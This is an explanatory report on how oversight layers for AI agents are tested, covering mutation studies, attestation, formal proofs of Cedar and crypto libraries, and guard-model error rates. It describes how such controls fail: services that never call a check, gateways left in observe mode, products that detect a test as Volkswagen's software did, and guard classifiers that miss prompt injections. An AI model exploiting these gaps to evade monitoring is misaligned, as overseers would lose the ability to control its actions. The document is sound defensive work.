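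Researchers disagree about how well mutation scores predict the discovery of real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied about 100,000 tests written by 11 language models for Java code with known bugs. Models whose tests killed more mutants also tended to find more real bugs, but the relationship was weak among test suites from a single model. They also point out that mutation testing starts from code that passes its tests, so it can't reveal a bug that is already there.

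For example, in Shaw's study the packaged cases flagged 243 mutants of the policy engines, and adding all 1,360 generated cases raised this to only 249. But the generated cases also found the study's only real defect, which was in a front end and was already in the code before Shaw made any mutants.

### When both engines make the same mistake

Shaw also made 350 mutants of the two engines and their shared code, and 343 of the mutants loaded. The table shows the strongest sign of trouble each one produced in the full set of cases.

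| Result | Rego rules | Python engine | Shared code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engines disagreed | 121 | 56 | 51 | 228 |
| An engine failed, or the policy would not compile | 3 | 1 | 13 | 17 |
| Only an argument rewrite changed | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Only a written expectation failed | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing changed | 45 | 3 | 38 | 86 |
| **All that loaded** | **173** | **63** | **107** | **343** |

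The engines disagreed on at least one case for 228 mutants (66%). In a working system, the decision point would then have refused to decide, so comparing the engines protects live calls as well as helping testers. Shaw inferred this refusal for most of the mutants and confirmed it on a running system for only a few. The protection also works only when a call makes the engines disagree. The median mutant among the 228 caused a disagreement in 127 of 1,539 cases, but 17 of them did so in only one.

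The live check would have missed the seven mutants that changed only a rewrite, because it compares failing rules and ignores rewrites. Shaw plans to correct this simple omission. Many of the 86 surviving mutants are probably equivalent to the original. Others affect boundary values that no test case contains, such as the longest permitted file path.

A more basic problem is that both engines use the same routines to prepare patterns, network addresses and file paths, partly to help them agree. An error in one of these routines can therefore give both engines the same wrong answer (a common-mode fault). Mutants in the shared code made the engines disagree less often (48%, against 70% for the Rego rules and 89% for the Python engine). The five mutants that only a written expectation caught were all in this code. Comparing the engines could not have revealed them, and neither could the generated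 cases, which have no expected results.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports the same weakness in tests of an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of the oval that a waiting aircraft flies, but it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own code. When a mutant made the aircraft too slow, the oval shrank by 24% and the expected width shrank with it, so the test passed. After Canedo based the expected width on the published flight procedure instead of the simulator's code, the test caught 8 more of 46 mutants.

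Independently written programs can still contain the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error, even across different agents and programming languages. Ambiguous wording in the specification caused some of the other shared failures.

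Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much such overlap limits the benefit of redundancy, using programs from 12 language models. Majority voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Redundancy still helped in both studies. Ron and colleagues found that voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

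If the person who designs both engines misunderstands a rule, the same error goes into both. Shaw's mutants can't measure this effect, because each one puts a single slip into one place. The 66% figure therefore describes accidental slips in the code, and comparing the engines would expose a misunderstanding much less often. Comparison with a formal model has the same weakness if the model's author shares the misunderstanding.

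The written expectations are the remaining defence, but Shaw produced those too, along with Oathpost, its adapters, the generated cases and the list of faults. The study's most useful findings are the ones that count against Oathpost, since its builder has little reason to invent them. Someone else needs to confirm the agreement figures. Outsiders can recompute every number from the published raw data, but they can't repeat the experiments because Shaw has not yet released Oathpost's source code.

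## Which failures can a fully tested component leave open?

Even if an independent laboratory repeated Shaw's experiments and confirmed every figure, a company running Oathpost could still suffer harm that no test of Oathpost would have predicted. One of the company's services might never request a decision, or its policy might not mention the harmful action. The company might be running different settings from the ones the laboratory tested. A dishonest supplier might build a product that behaves well only during tests. Finding these failures requires evidence from outside the conformance suite.

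### A check that new services never called

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for a bank's support desk. Under the bank's rule, the agent needs verified authorisation before it reads or changes any data about people in sensitive categories, such as VIP customers. The developers had built a server-side check for deposit accounts that followed fixed rules and had passed its tests. It covered new VIP deposit accounts automatically, but none of the services added later for loans, brokerage and client records called it.

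No test that starts by calling the deposit check could have revealed this. Microsoft found the gap by testing the whole agent with ASSERT, a tool that turns a written requirement into test conversations. The requirement didn't mention deposit accounts, so ASSERT generated requests about all four kinds of record. It also recorded the order of the tool calls, so a reviewer could see whether data was released after authorisation or without any check.

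Microsoft then compared three versions of the agent on the same set of cases. The original broke the authorisation rule in 8% of cases. A version with a more defensive prompt broke it in 6%, and a version with one rule shared by all the services never broke it. None of the three mishandled a permitted request.

The comparison used 72 single prompts, and Microsoft ran 72 longer conversations as a separate stress test. The percentages for the single prompts amount to about six failures, falling to four with the defensive prompt and none with the shared rule. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the defensive prompt helped. The shared rule's result is more convincing because the rule gives the same answer every time and applies to every service. All the cases were synthetic, so they don't show how often real banks have this problem.

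The shared rule could develop a gap of its own. It reads the customer's category from the record that a service returns, and treats a customer with no category as an ordinary customer. If the bank adds a service that doesn't report categories, the rule won't protect VIP customers whose records come from that service.

To find such gaps, someone has to list everything the agent can do, using sources other than the oversight layer's own records, then check the log for a decision matching each action. Tools that measure which action paths a control covers can automate much of this, but they can't report actions they never receive. The bank's deposit check presumably covered everything it needed to when the developers wrote it, so the bank would need to repeat this work whenever it adds a service.

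### A perfect copy of a weak design

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for new digital signature schemes that resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and NIST advanced it to the third round on 14 May 2026, according to the timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a much better attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

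HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. To recover the key, an attacker must work out how the public version of the lattice relates to a simpler one. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before, which halves the effective size of the key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

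Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size could have restored the lost security, but HAWK would have lost the efficiency that made it attractive. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the design was less secure than hoped but not completely broken.

No test vector could have revealed the weakness. The attack changed the estimate of how much an outsider could work out from HAWK's outputs, but it didn't make any of them incorrect, so a perfect implementation would have passed every vector on both 27 July and 29 July.

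A specification can also fail by leaving something out. HAWK's specification claimed security properties beyond preventing forgery. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted that claim for the scheme exactly as specified, partly because the reference software hardly checks whether a public key is valid. By contrast, the missing key check in the ML-KEM libraries was a conformance error, because the ML-KEM standard requires it. A suite derived from a specification will have no negative test for a check that the specification doesn't require.

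Evidence that a design is weak comes from people trying to break it, and a lack of such evidence is hard to interpret. Ducas recalls that three or four earlier attacks on HAWK had come very close, so the two years it went unbroken were weaker evidence of its security than they may have seemed.

Claimed attacks need checking too. In June 2026, another team conjectured a far more damaging attack on HAWK, based on four assumptions it had not tested. Saarinen spent about two days implementing the attack with the help of AI models and found that one assumption failed. A quantity that governs how many guesses the attack needs rose from 242 to 87,330 when the problem size doubled. Anthropic's attack was easier to confirm because the company could run it from start to finish.

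This kind of review is becoming cheaper. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person directing the model was not an expert in lattices. Checking the results can take longer than finding them. Anthropic reports that the model needed a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and that two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident it was correct.

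### A policy with something missing

An agent's policy is a specification too, but it rarely gets a public competition to find its weaknesses. The purchasing agent in Koch's example can look up contracts, compare quotes, draft orders and write to vendors. The invented company that runs it sets five requirements:

- Only approved vendors may receive orders.
- Purchases above 5,000 euros need a person's approval.
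- The agent may use only the systems that its job requires.
- Supplier rankings should be fair, explainable and open to challenge.
- The company must be able to trace and replay every action that changes something.

None of these five requirements restricts what the agent may tell a vendor. Suppose it sends one approved supplier a rival's confidential quote. An oversight layer that enforced all five correctly would let the message through, and a conformance suite derived from them would not check that such messages are blocked. Refusing everything the policy doesn't permit is a sensible default for tools that nobody thought about, but it would not help here, because writing to vendors is part of the agent's job.

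Requirements can also lose some of their meaning when a programmer turns them into rules. Koch recommends checking whether a control still serves the original requirement's purpose or has narrowed it misleadingly. For example, a rule that lists the systems an agent may open depends on how well someone judged which ones the job needs.

The most direct way to find missing rules is to start from possible harms. Someone who knows the business goes through the agent's tools, asks what damage each could do even in ordinary use, and checks whether a rule would prevent it. Trials of the whole system can reveal harms that nobody listed, such as the guessed email addresses in Millstone and colleagues' benchmark.

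### Different settings in use

A laboratory tests one version of a product with one set of settings. Afterwards, the supplier releases updates, the operator edits the policy, and the language model's provider may replace the model. Any of these changes can make the test results outdated.

Observe mode is a simple example. The open-source gateway *cMCP* checks tool calls that agents make over the Model Context Protocol. It has three modes: "enforcing" (enforce mode), "advisory" (observe mode), and "silent", which evaluates the policy without logging or blocking anything. The default is enforcing, but the sample configuration in the quick-start instructions sets advisory.

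That is reasonable for a first trial. But if an operator copied the sample into a live system, the gateway would log correct denials and block nothing. It could still have passed every conformance test in enforcing mode.

An operator can detect settings that let forbidden requests through by sending the live system a harmless request that the policy forbids, then checking at the tool whether it ran. The result holds only until someone changes the settings. The test also doesn't help a customer or regulator who can't send requests to the system and doesn't trust the operator's account.

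### What attestation adds

Attestation is a signed statement, produced with the help of special hardware, of which code a computer is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used it to let an agent's developer prove that a particular guardrail had run before the agent gave its answer. The method has four steps:

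1. The platform computes a hash, m, of the guardrail and the program around it as they load.
2. The developer's agent loads afterwards, inside that program. It isn't part of m, so the developer can keep it secret.
3. When the agent answers input x with response r, the program computes d = Hash(x, r), and the platform signs m and d together.
4. The user checks the signature with the platform's public key, compares m with the hash of the published code, and recomputes d.

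The value m won't match if the developer has changed the guardrail, and d won't match if someone has altered the response. Jin and colleagues simulated both kinds of tampering, as well as changes to the signed statement itself, and the checks detected all 210 attempts. The protected environment made responses about 34% slower on average. It also needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, a difference of about 18 cents.

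The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but its decision may still have been wrong. In the same experiments, the content-safety guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe examples, so nearly half could have passed with a valid proof attached. Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising the method as proof of safety.

The hash doesn't fully establish which model was running either. The guardrail program got its decisions from a language model through another company's service. The hash covers the program, so it would stay the same if that company replaced the model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

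TRACE is an open specification that applies attestation to records of what an agent did. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and OPAQUE developed it, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance. The sample record in the draft specification, *TRACE*, includes the model's version, a hash of the policy, the enforcement mode, the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript. If the laboratory's report lists the same details, an auditor could compare the two and notice a changed policy or a system left in observe mode.

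The comparison covers only what was measured. cMCP, which produces TRACE records, was originally described as hashing the policy when the gateway starts. A newer description, *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, adds the installed code and the configuration to the measurement, and has the gateway produce a new attestation whenever it reloads the policy. This is a significant improvement because a settings change can disable a policy without changing its text.

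*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes the remaining limits. Siddique is an executive at OPAQUE and so has little reason to exaggerate them. Attestation can't show that the policy is the right one. It also requires trust in the hardware's maker, and researchers with physical access to fully patched machines have extracted the keys that sign attestation statements. For now, cMCP's records cover the gateway but not the tool server behind it, so they can show that the gateway allowed a search but not what the server then did.

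Attestation would not have helped the bank either, because its deposit check could have had a valid attestation while the loan service released data without calling the check.

At the Advanced level of its toolkit, Microsoft asks operators for attestation in the form of a hardware measurement from "a production or staging run". A staging system is a copy used for testing before release, so a measurement taken there does not show what customers are using.

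### A product that recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software used signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

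The laboratory equipment had measured the emissions correctly each time. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that met the emissions limits in the laboratory far exceeded them there. The company offered other explanations for over a year before it admitted what the software did.

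Attestation would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. Reading the code could have exposed it, since Moritz Contag and colleagues analysed the engine software in 2017 and found the part that detected tests.

A supplier of oversight layers can create a milder version of this problem without being dishonest. Many products have a mode for development and testing. In cMCP, for example, this mode replaces the secure hardware with ordinary software so that programmers can try the gateway on any computer. If a laboratory tests a product in this mode, the results may not apply to the version that customers run.

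### Public and withheld tests

Microsoft publishes all nine of its toolkit's test files, and a company that wants to claim conformance runs them itself and supplies the results. Because the tests are public, developers can run them after every change, suppliers who fail can see why, and outsiders can find mistakes in the tests, such as the wrong sum in ACGP's example.

A supplier can adjust a product until it passes the published cases, without fixing the underlying fault. Monte Carlo tests of encryption hardware began partly as a defence against this. Developers can also do it by accident if they keep fixing failures in the published cases and never try others.

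Withheld tests avoid this because the supplier can't prepare for them. Another part of the bank study concerned customers who pressured the agent by claiming authority they hadn't proved. When Microsoft ran 120 unseen cases, a stricter prompt and a separate classifier both stopped every improper request. But the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the original agent. The developers might have missed these additional errors if they had tested only the requests they had in mind when they wrote the prompt.

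Keeping tests secret has drawbacks. A supplier who fails a withheld test can't check whether the test was wrong. Each use may reveal something about the test, so the testers have to keep writing new cases. Everyone also has to trust whoever holds the tests.

NIST's current system is a good compromise because the procedures are public but the inputs are new for each session. A laboratory could test oversight layers similarly. It could announce that it will test a cap on search results but choose the cap, the tool and the caller's role on the day of the test, so that a product with stored answers would fail.

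New inputs are less useful against a product that detects the laboratory rather than the test cases. The EPA responded to Volkswagen by telling carmakers, a week after its notice, that it would also test cars under other driving conditions. Officials declined to say which.

The closest equivalent to a road test for an oversight layer is to run a sample of calls from the live system through the copy the laboratory tested and compare the decisions. Oathpost's audit events already contain the input and policy version this would require. A difference would mean that the live system has changed since the test or that the product behaves differently when someone is testing it. The laboratory would also need a separate record from the tools to confirm that the live system enforced its decisions.

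## Can formal models and proofs fill the gaps that tests leave?

A mathematical proof can cover every query that the research assistant might send, which no test suite can do. But people often prove things about a formal model, a precise but simplified description of a program, and the running program may behave differently. People have used proofs to find and remove errors in a policy language, a monitoring tool and cryptographic libraries. Most of the errors that the proofs missed were in code that no proof covered, but a few were in the models.

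### How Amazon checks Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Each policy either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar's authorizer, which acts as the decision point, combines the policies with one rule:

ALLOW ⇔ (at least one permit policy matches) ∧ (no forbid policy matches)

In every other case the answer is DENY. Cedar therefore refuses a request that matches no policy (default deny) or that matches a forbid policy, however many permit policies also match (forbid overrides permit). *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) likens forbid policies to guardrails for this reason.

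Suppose one policy permits the research assistant to search filings, and another forbids searches with a limit above 100. A search for 100 results matches only the permit policy, so Cedar allows it. A search for 500 matches both, so Cedar refuses it. Cedar also refuses a payment, which matches neither.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how AWS checks that its software follows this rule:

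1. The developers write a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. The model runs like any other program but leaves out optimisations and detailed error messages. In 2024 it had 1,673 lines. The production code, written in Rust, had 15,693, including some parts with no model.
2. They prove properties of the model. Default deny and "forbid overrides permit" are two of the seven. Two others are that the order of the policies never affects the decision and that evaluation always finishes.
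3. They generate millions of random policies and requests and send each one to both the model and the production code. If the answers differ, at least one of the two programs is wrong.

In the last step, the model provides an expected result for every random input, whereas Shaw's generated cases had none. One of the programs being compared also comes with proofs, unlike either of Oathpost's two engines.

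The proofs hold for every request, but only in the model, and only testing connects them to the code customers run. AWS considered two ways to close this gap. It could have run code generated from Lean, but that code would have been hard to debug, and few programmers know Lean. It could also have proved properties of the Rust code directly, but the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

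When a random policy and a random request are generated separately, they seldom have anything to do with each other, and the test mostly exercises error handling. So the developers start with a schema, which lists the kinds of users, actions and data, and generate policies and requests to fit it. One generator reached every line of the code under test, but many of its inputs still exercised error handling. In another generator's output, 35.5% of the conditions were simply "true" or "false". Adding a further generator reduced that share to 9.7%. The tests run daily, for six hours on each target.

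### What AWS found, and what it missed

By 2024 the developers had found 4 bugs while writing proofs and 21 through random testing. They also listed 9 bugs that the random tests had missed.

| Part of Cedar | Model in Lean | Found while proving | Found by random tests | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | Yes | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Validator | Yes | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Policy parser, printer and formatter | No | – | 8 | 2 |
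| Schema parser and public interface | No | – | 0 | 3 |

The validator checks policies for mistakes, such as reading a field that doesn't exist, before anyone uses them. One of the four bugs could make it run forever. The inputs that trigger it are so rare that random testing had almost no chance of producing one. The developers found this bug when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

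Some of the 21 bugs were not in the production code. In one case, the model wrongly rejected a valid network address. In another, the two programs measured text length differently, and the developers dropped the feature because they thought it would confuse users.

The parser, which turns a policy's text into the structure that Cedar evaluates, had no model in 2024. Lean had no library support for building one, and the developers weren't sure what they could prove about the parser. Instead, they tested that printing a policy and parsing it again gives back the same policy, which exposed six bugs. But those tests started from well-formed policies, so they missed some malformed ones that crashed the parser and others that it should have rejected. The developers also fed the parser random bytes, but this found no bugs.

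The most worrying missed bug was in the evaluator, which had a model, proofs and daily random tests. Its production code handled the "in" operator incorrectly, and the tests never generated an input that exposed the error. Policies use this operator to check whether a user belongs to a group, so mishandling it can change who gets access.

A proved property can also be narrower than its name suggests. If evaluating a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores that policy. This is safe for a permit policy, but not always for a forbid policy. Suppose a faulty front end drops the limit from its description of a search. The forbid policy can't compare a missing limit with 100, so evaluating it causes an error and Cedar ignores it. The permit policy still matches, and Cedar allows the search. The property "forbid overrides permit" still holds, because it covers only forbid policies that match.

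An operator can avoid this by writing the cap into the permit policy, as "permit searches with a limit of at most 100". The same error would then keep the permit from applying, and Cedar would deny the search. The validator also helps, but it rules out such errors only for requests that fit the schema, and a search without a limit may not fit it.

### Cedar in front of AI agents

Amazon brought Cedar to AI agents in 2025 and 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between agents and their tools. Once an operator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every tool call that no Cedar policy permits. It also hides from the agent any tool that the policies would never permit. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also has a built-in Cedar check for tool calls, according to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool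 authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*.

Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a program to turn policies into logical formulas. A solver can then check a property for every possible request, which no set of test vectors can do. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the policy look stricter. The analysis labels the new policy "more permissive" before anyone uses it.

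This helps people judge whether a policy is adequate. But AWS overstates the benefit when it offers "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The solver can establish exactly what a policy permits, but a person still has to decide whether that was the intention. AWS also lets operators describe a rule in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. Automatic checks then look for references to tools that don't exist and for policies that allow everything or nothing, but they would miss a translation that capped searches at 1,000 instead of 100.

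In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, AWS describes its Lean work as proving the correctness of the policy language, Cedar. That is fair if readers take "language" literally, since the proofs don't cover the gateway, which checks only the traffic that operators route through it. The proofs also don't show that policies are enforced, because every theorem about Cedar still holds when an operator leaves the policy engine in observe mode, which AWS calls log-only.

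### A verified monitor as referee

Runtime verification researchers build monitors, which are programs that read a stream of events and report any that break a rule. The rules often involve time and more than one event. For example, a rule might require a person to approve any order above 5,000 euros no more than a day before a purchasing agent places it. Monitors for such rules are complicated, and an error in the monitor can hide a violation.

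*A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof establishes that VeriMon reports only true matches for a rule and eventually reports all of them. The researchers generated VeriMon's code, about 2,800 lines, from the definitions they had proved correct, whereas AWS wrote its production code by hand. VeriMon was slower than MonPoly, an established monitor without a proof. On one rule, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second, while MonPoly processed 23,000.

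The researchers then used VeriMon as the oracle for testing MonPoly and another monitor, DejaVu. They generated random rules with two to five operators and up to six variables. For each combination of size and number of variables, they made 1,000 rules and ran each one on four random event streams of 20 to 100 entries. They left out rules that the monitor under test did not support.

The researchers found two errors in MonPoly, a tool that people already relied on. It could report a violation at a position after the end of the stream, where there was no event. It also gave wrong answers for one pattern of rule that triggered a heavily optimised part of its code. The proof did not cover MonPoly, but it gave the researchers trustworthy answers to compare with MonPoly's, which is how they found the errors.

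DejaVu differed from VeriMon in three ways, all involving rules with equalities or other arithmetic comparisons. One difference arose because DejaVu's developers had chosen and documented their own definition, while VeriMon followed the standard one. Each tool's answer was correct under the definition it used, so a person had to read the documentation to decide whether the difference was a bug.

Like Cedar's parser, VeriMon's has not been proved correct. The researchers reused MonPoly's code for reading rules and event logs, and wrote about 130 lines to connect it to the verified part. An error in the reused code would be a common-mode fault, affecting both MonPoly and VeriMon.

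### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen has proved correct parts of the ML-KEM and ML-DSA code in its cryptographic library, Libcrux. A dispute about what those proofs cover began with a bug in November 2025. On some ARM processors, the library replaced a missing instruction with code that no proof covered, and that code passed the wrong arguments. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) records that this corrupted SHA-3 hashes and led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

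*On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes more defects, also in code without proofs. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, the firm behind Crucible, published it on 5 February. One defect was in hpke-rs, another Cryspen library, where a 32-bit message counter could return to zero and reuse values that must never repeat. In another case, which Kobeissi added in March, a verified decryption routine correctly reported an invalid message, but the unverified code around it crashed instead of handling the error.

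Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He argues that proofs can remove whole classes of bug, such as memory errors and faulty arithmetic, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. The guarantees cover only the verified modules, and other code needs ordinary review and testing, including with Wycheproof's vectors. Bhargavan admitted introducing the November bug and wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

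Bhargavan's best evidence is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, most of the bugs users found were in those 1,800 lines. But the developers twice found an error in the specification they had been proving the code against.

Symbolic Software soon reported errors of that kind in libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) describes three in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM. The clearest concerns decompression, which turns a number x, stored in d bits, back into an approximation of the original. The standard's formula, with the brackets meaning "round down", is:

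decompress(x) = ⌊(3,329 · x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The term 2^(d−1) is half the divisor, which makes the division round to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification instead used 1,664, a constant that belongs in the compression formula. With d = 1, this turned a stored 0 into 832. Symbolic Software exaggerates when it writes that the two formulas give different results on every input, since both turn 0 into 0 when d = 11. But the results differ often enough that a handful of test values would have exposed the mistake.

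The Rust code had the right formula, so a proof that it matched this specification should have failed. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the build admitted the proof, meaning it accepted the proof without checking it. Running the specification and the code on the same inputs, as AWS does with Cedar, would also have shown the difference.

Another of the three errors was a false statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but its build skipped slow proofs by default. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned them on. That finding seems to conflict with Bhargavan's earlier statement that any change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

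On 17 February, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reported two errors in the running code for ML-DSA signatures. In one, the verifier compared a value with a limit about twice as high as the standard's, so the check could never reject anything. Ordinary use would not have revealed the fault, because an honest signer never exceeds the real limit. Both errors were in modules whose proofs the build accepted without checking by default, and Cryspen fixed them on 4 March. Two days after the original post, Symbolic Software added a fourth specification error, a definition of multiplication that multiplied the first number by itself instead of by the second. Deployed software was unaffected, because the processor does the real multiplication.

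Kobeissi had posted the first version of *Verification Theatre* (2026) on 5 February and kept revising it until 25 June. The final version counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specification or proof code, and Kobeissi reported all four after Bhargavan's reply.

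Both men have a stake in the argument. Symbolic Software audits cryptographic code and has its own ML-KEM library, while Bhargavan works for Cryspen and, according to Symbolic Software, wrote the faulty ML-KEM specification. Much of their disagreement is about what "verified code" means. None of the four later errors made the program compute a wrong answer, so they don't contradict Bhargavan's sentence if "code" means the program. His sentence is also consistent with Crucible's results in March, when libcrux passed every ML-KEM test that ran. But customers who read "verified" in the documentation would reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked the proofs, and Kobeissi has the stronger case on that point.

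### What a proof covers

Every verified system has a "verification boundary", Kobeissi's term for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's and Cryspen's verified cryptographic libraries, but the projects differed in how well they documented the boundary and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

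A proof covers a particular model, a stated property and the code inside a declared boundary. If a supplier tells the research assistant's operator that its oversight layer provably refuses searches for more than 100 results, the operator should ask about all three.

If the proof is about a model of the product, the supplier needs to show how and how often it compares the two. The model also needs checking, for instance with test vectors written by somebody else.

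A true theorem can leave out something the operator cares about, so the exact property proved matters. Cryspen's proofs, for example, concern whether the library computes the right outputs. Bhargavan notes that a compiler can turn carefully written code into a program whose running time depends on secret data, and that Cryspen proves nothing about this in the compiled program. An attacker who can measure the running time might learn part of a key even if every output is correct. For the search cap, the supplier should say what the theorem assumes when a request arrives with no limit.

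The operator can check the boundary by asking for a list of the files the proofs cover and a log showing that the supplier's build checked those proofs for the version on sale. The list will probably include the decision point and leave out the parser, the front ends and the tools. The overly broad searches in Millstone and colleagues' benchmark arose in a tool, which their formal model covered only by assumption.

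## How can a component that is only usually right be tested?

A supplier can prove that an oversight layer refuses searches for more than 100 results, because any program can compare a number with 100. Other rules can't be reduced to a comparison like this. Suppose the research assistant can also send email, and the operator forbids it to disclose confidential client information. Whether an email does that depends on its meaning, so the layer may pass the question to a guard model. A guard model is either a classifier trained on examples of good and bad content, or a general language model that receives the policy and the proposed action and returns a verdict.

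A guard model makes some mistakes even when nothing is broken, so a single wrong answer doesn't show whether it is good enough to use. Testers have to estimate how often it is wrong and on what kinds of input. They can still test the software around the guard with ordinary test vectors.

### Why test vectors fit guard models badly

Test vectors suit a rule engine well, because each input has one correct output. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) expresses four data-protection principles as logical rules and implements them in three policy systems. The three systems agreed on every event they checked. But the rules depend on knowing which kinds of personal data a message contains, and a separate component has to extract that from ordinary text. With perfect extraction, none of the test attacks succeeded. With the same rules and a simulated 10%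 error rate in the extraction, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the false-alarm rate was as high as 16%.

A guard model's specification is often a sentence of prose. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) turned rules from companies' design documents into instructions for a language model. Under the policy for a human resources application, an employee may ask to update an address, but the guard should block a message that contains the address itself. Many real messages fall between those two, and reasonable people would label them differently. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models they tested, matched the expected answers 68% to 73% of the time.

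A mismatch can therefore mean that the guard made a mistake or that the person who labelled the case was too strict. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that approves or denies risky actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases across three attack categories. When further categories were included, such as destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%. The paper says that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with this judgement.

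Some evaluators also use a language model as the oracle, which adds its own errors to the result. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* recommends running such a model several times on the same data and having people check any case where its verdicts differ.

The guard's own verdicts can vary too. In the ToolRosetta experiment, Demirkiran changed the formatting of actions without changing their meaning, and up to about 5% of a guard's verdicts changed. Some of these changes were random, because guards that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to identical requests. A guard that does this would fail the determinism requirement in Microsoft's suite.

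### Two kinds of error

A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the guard blocks a harmless action. A miss, or false negative, occurs when it allows a harmful one. Each has its own rate:

false-positive rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions

miss rate = harmful actions allowed / all harmful actions

A more cautious guard usually has fewer misses and more false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for the classifier that reviews actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier runs a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags.

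| | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The effect of these rates depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. With both stages, the classifier would block about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless actions, so only one blocked action in six would be harmful. Claude Code can tolerate these false alarms because the agent usually finds another way to do the work, but a person who had to review every block would soon expect each one to be a false alarm.

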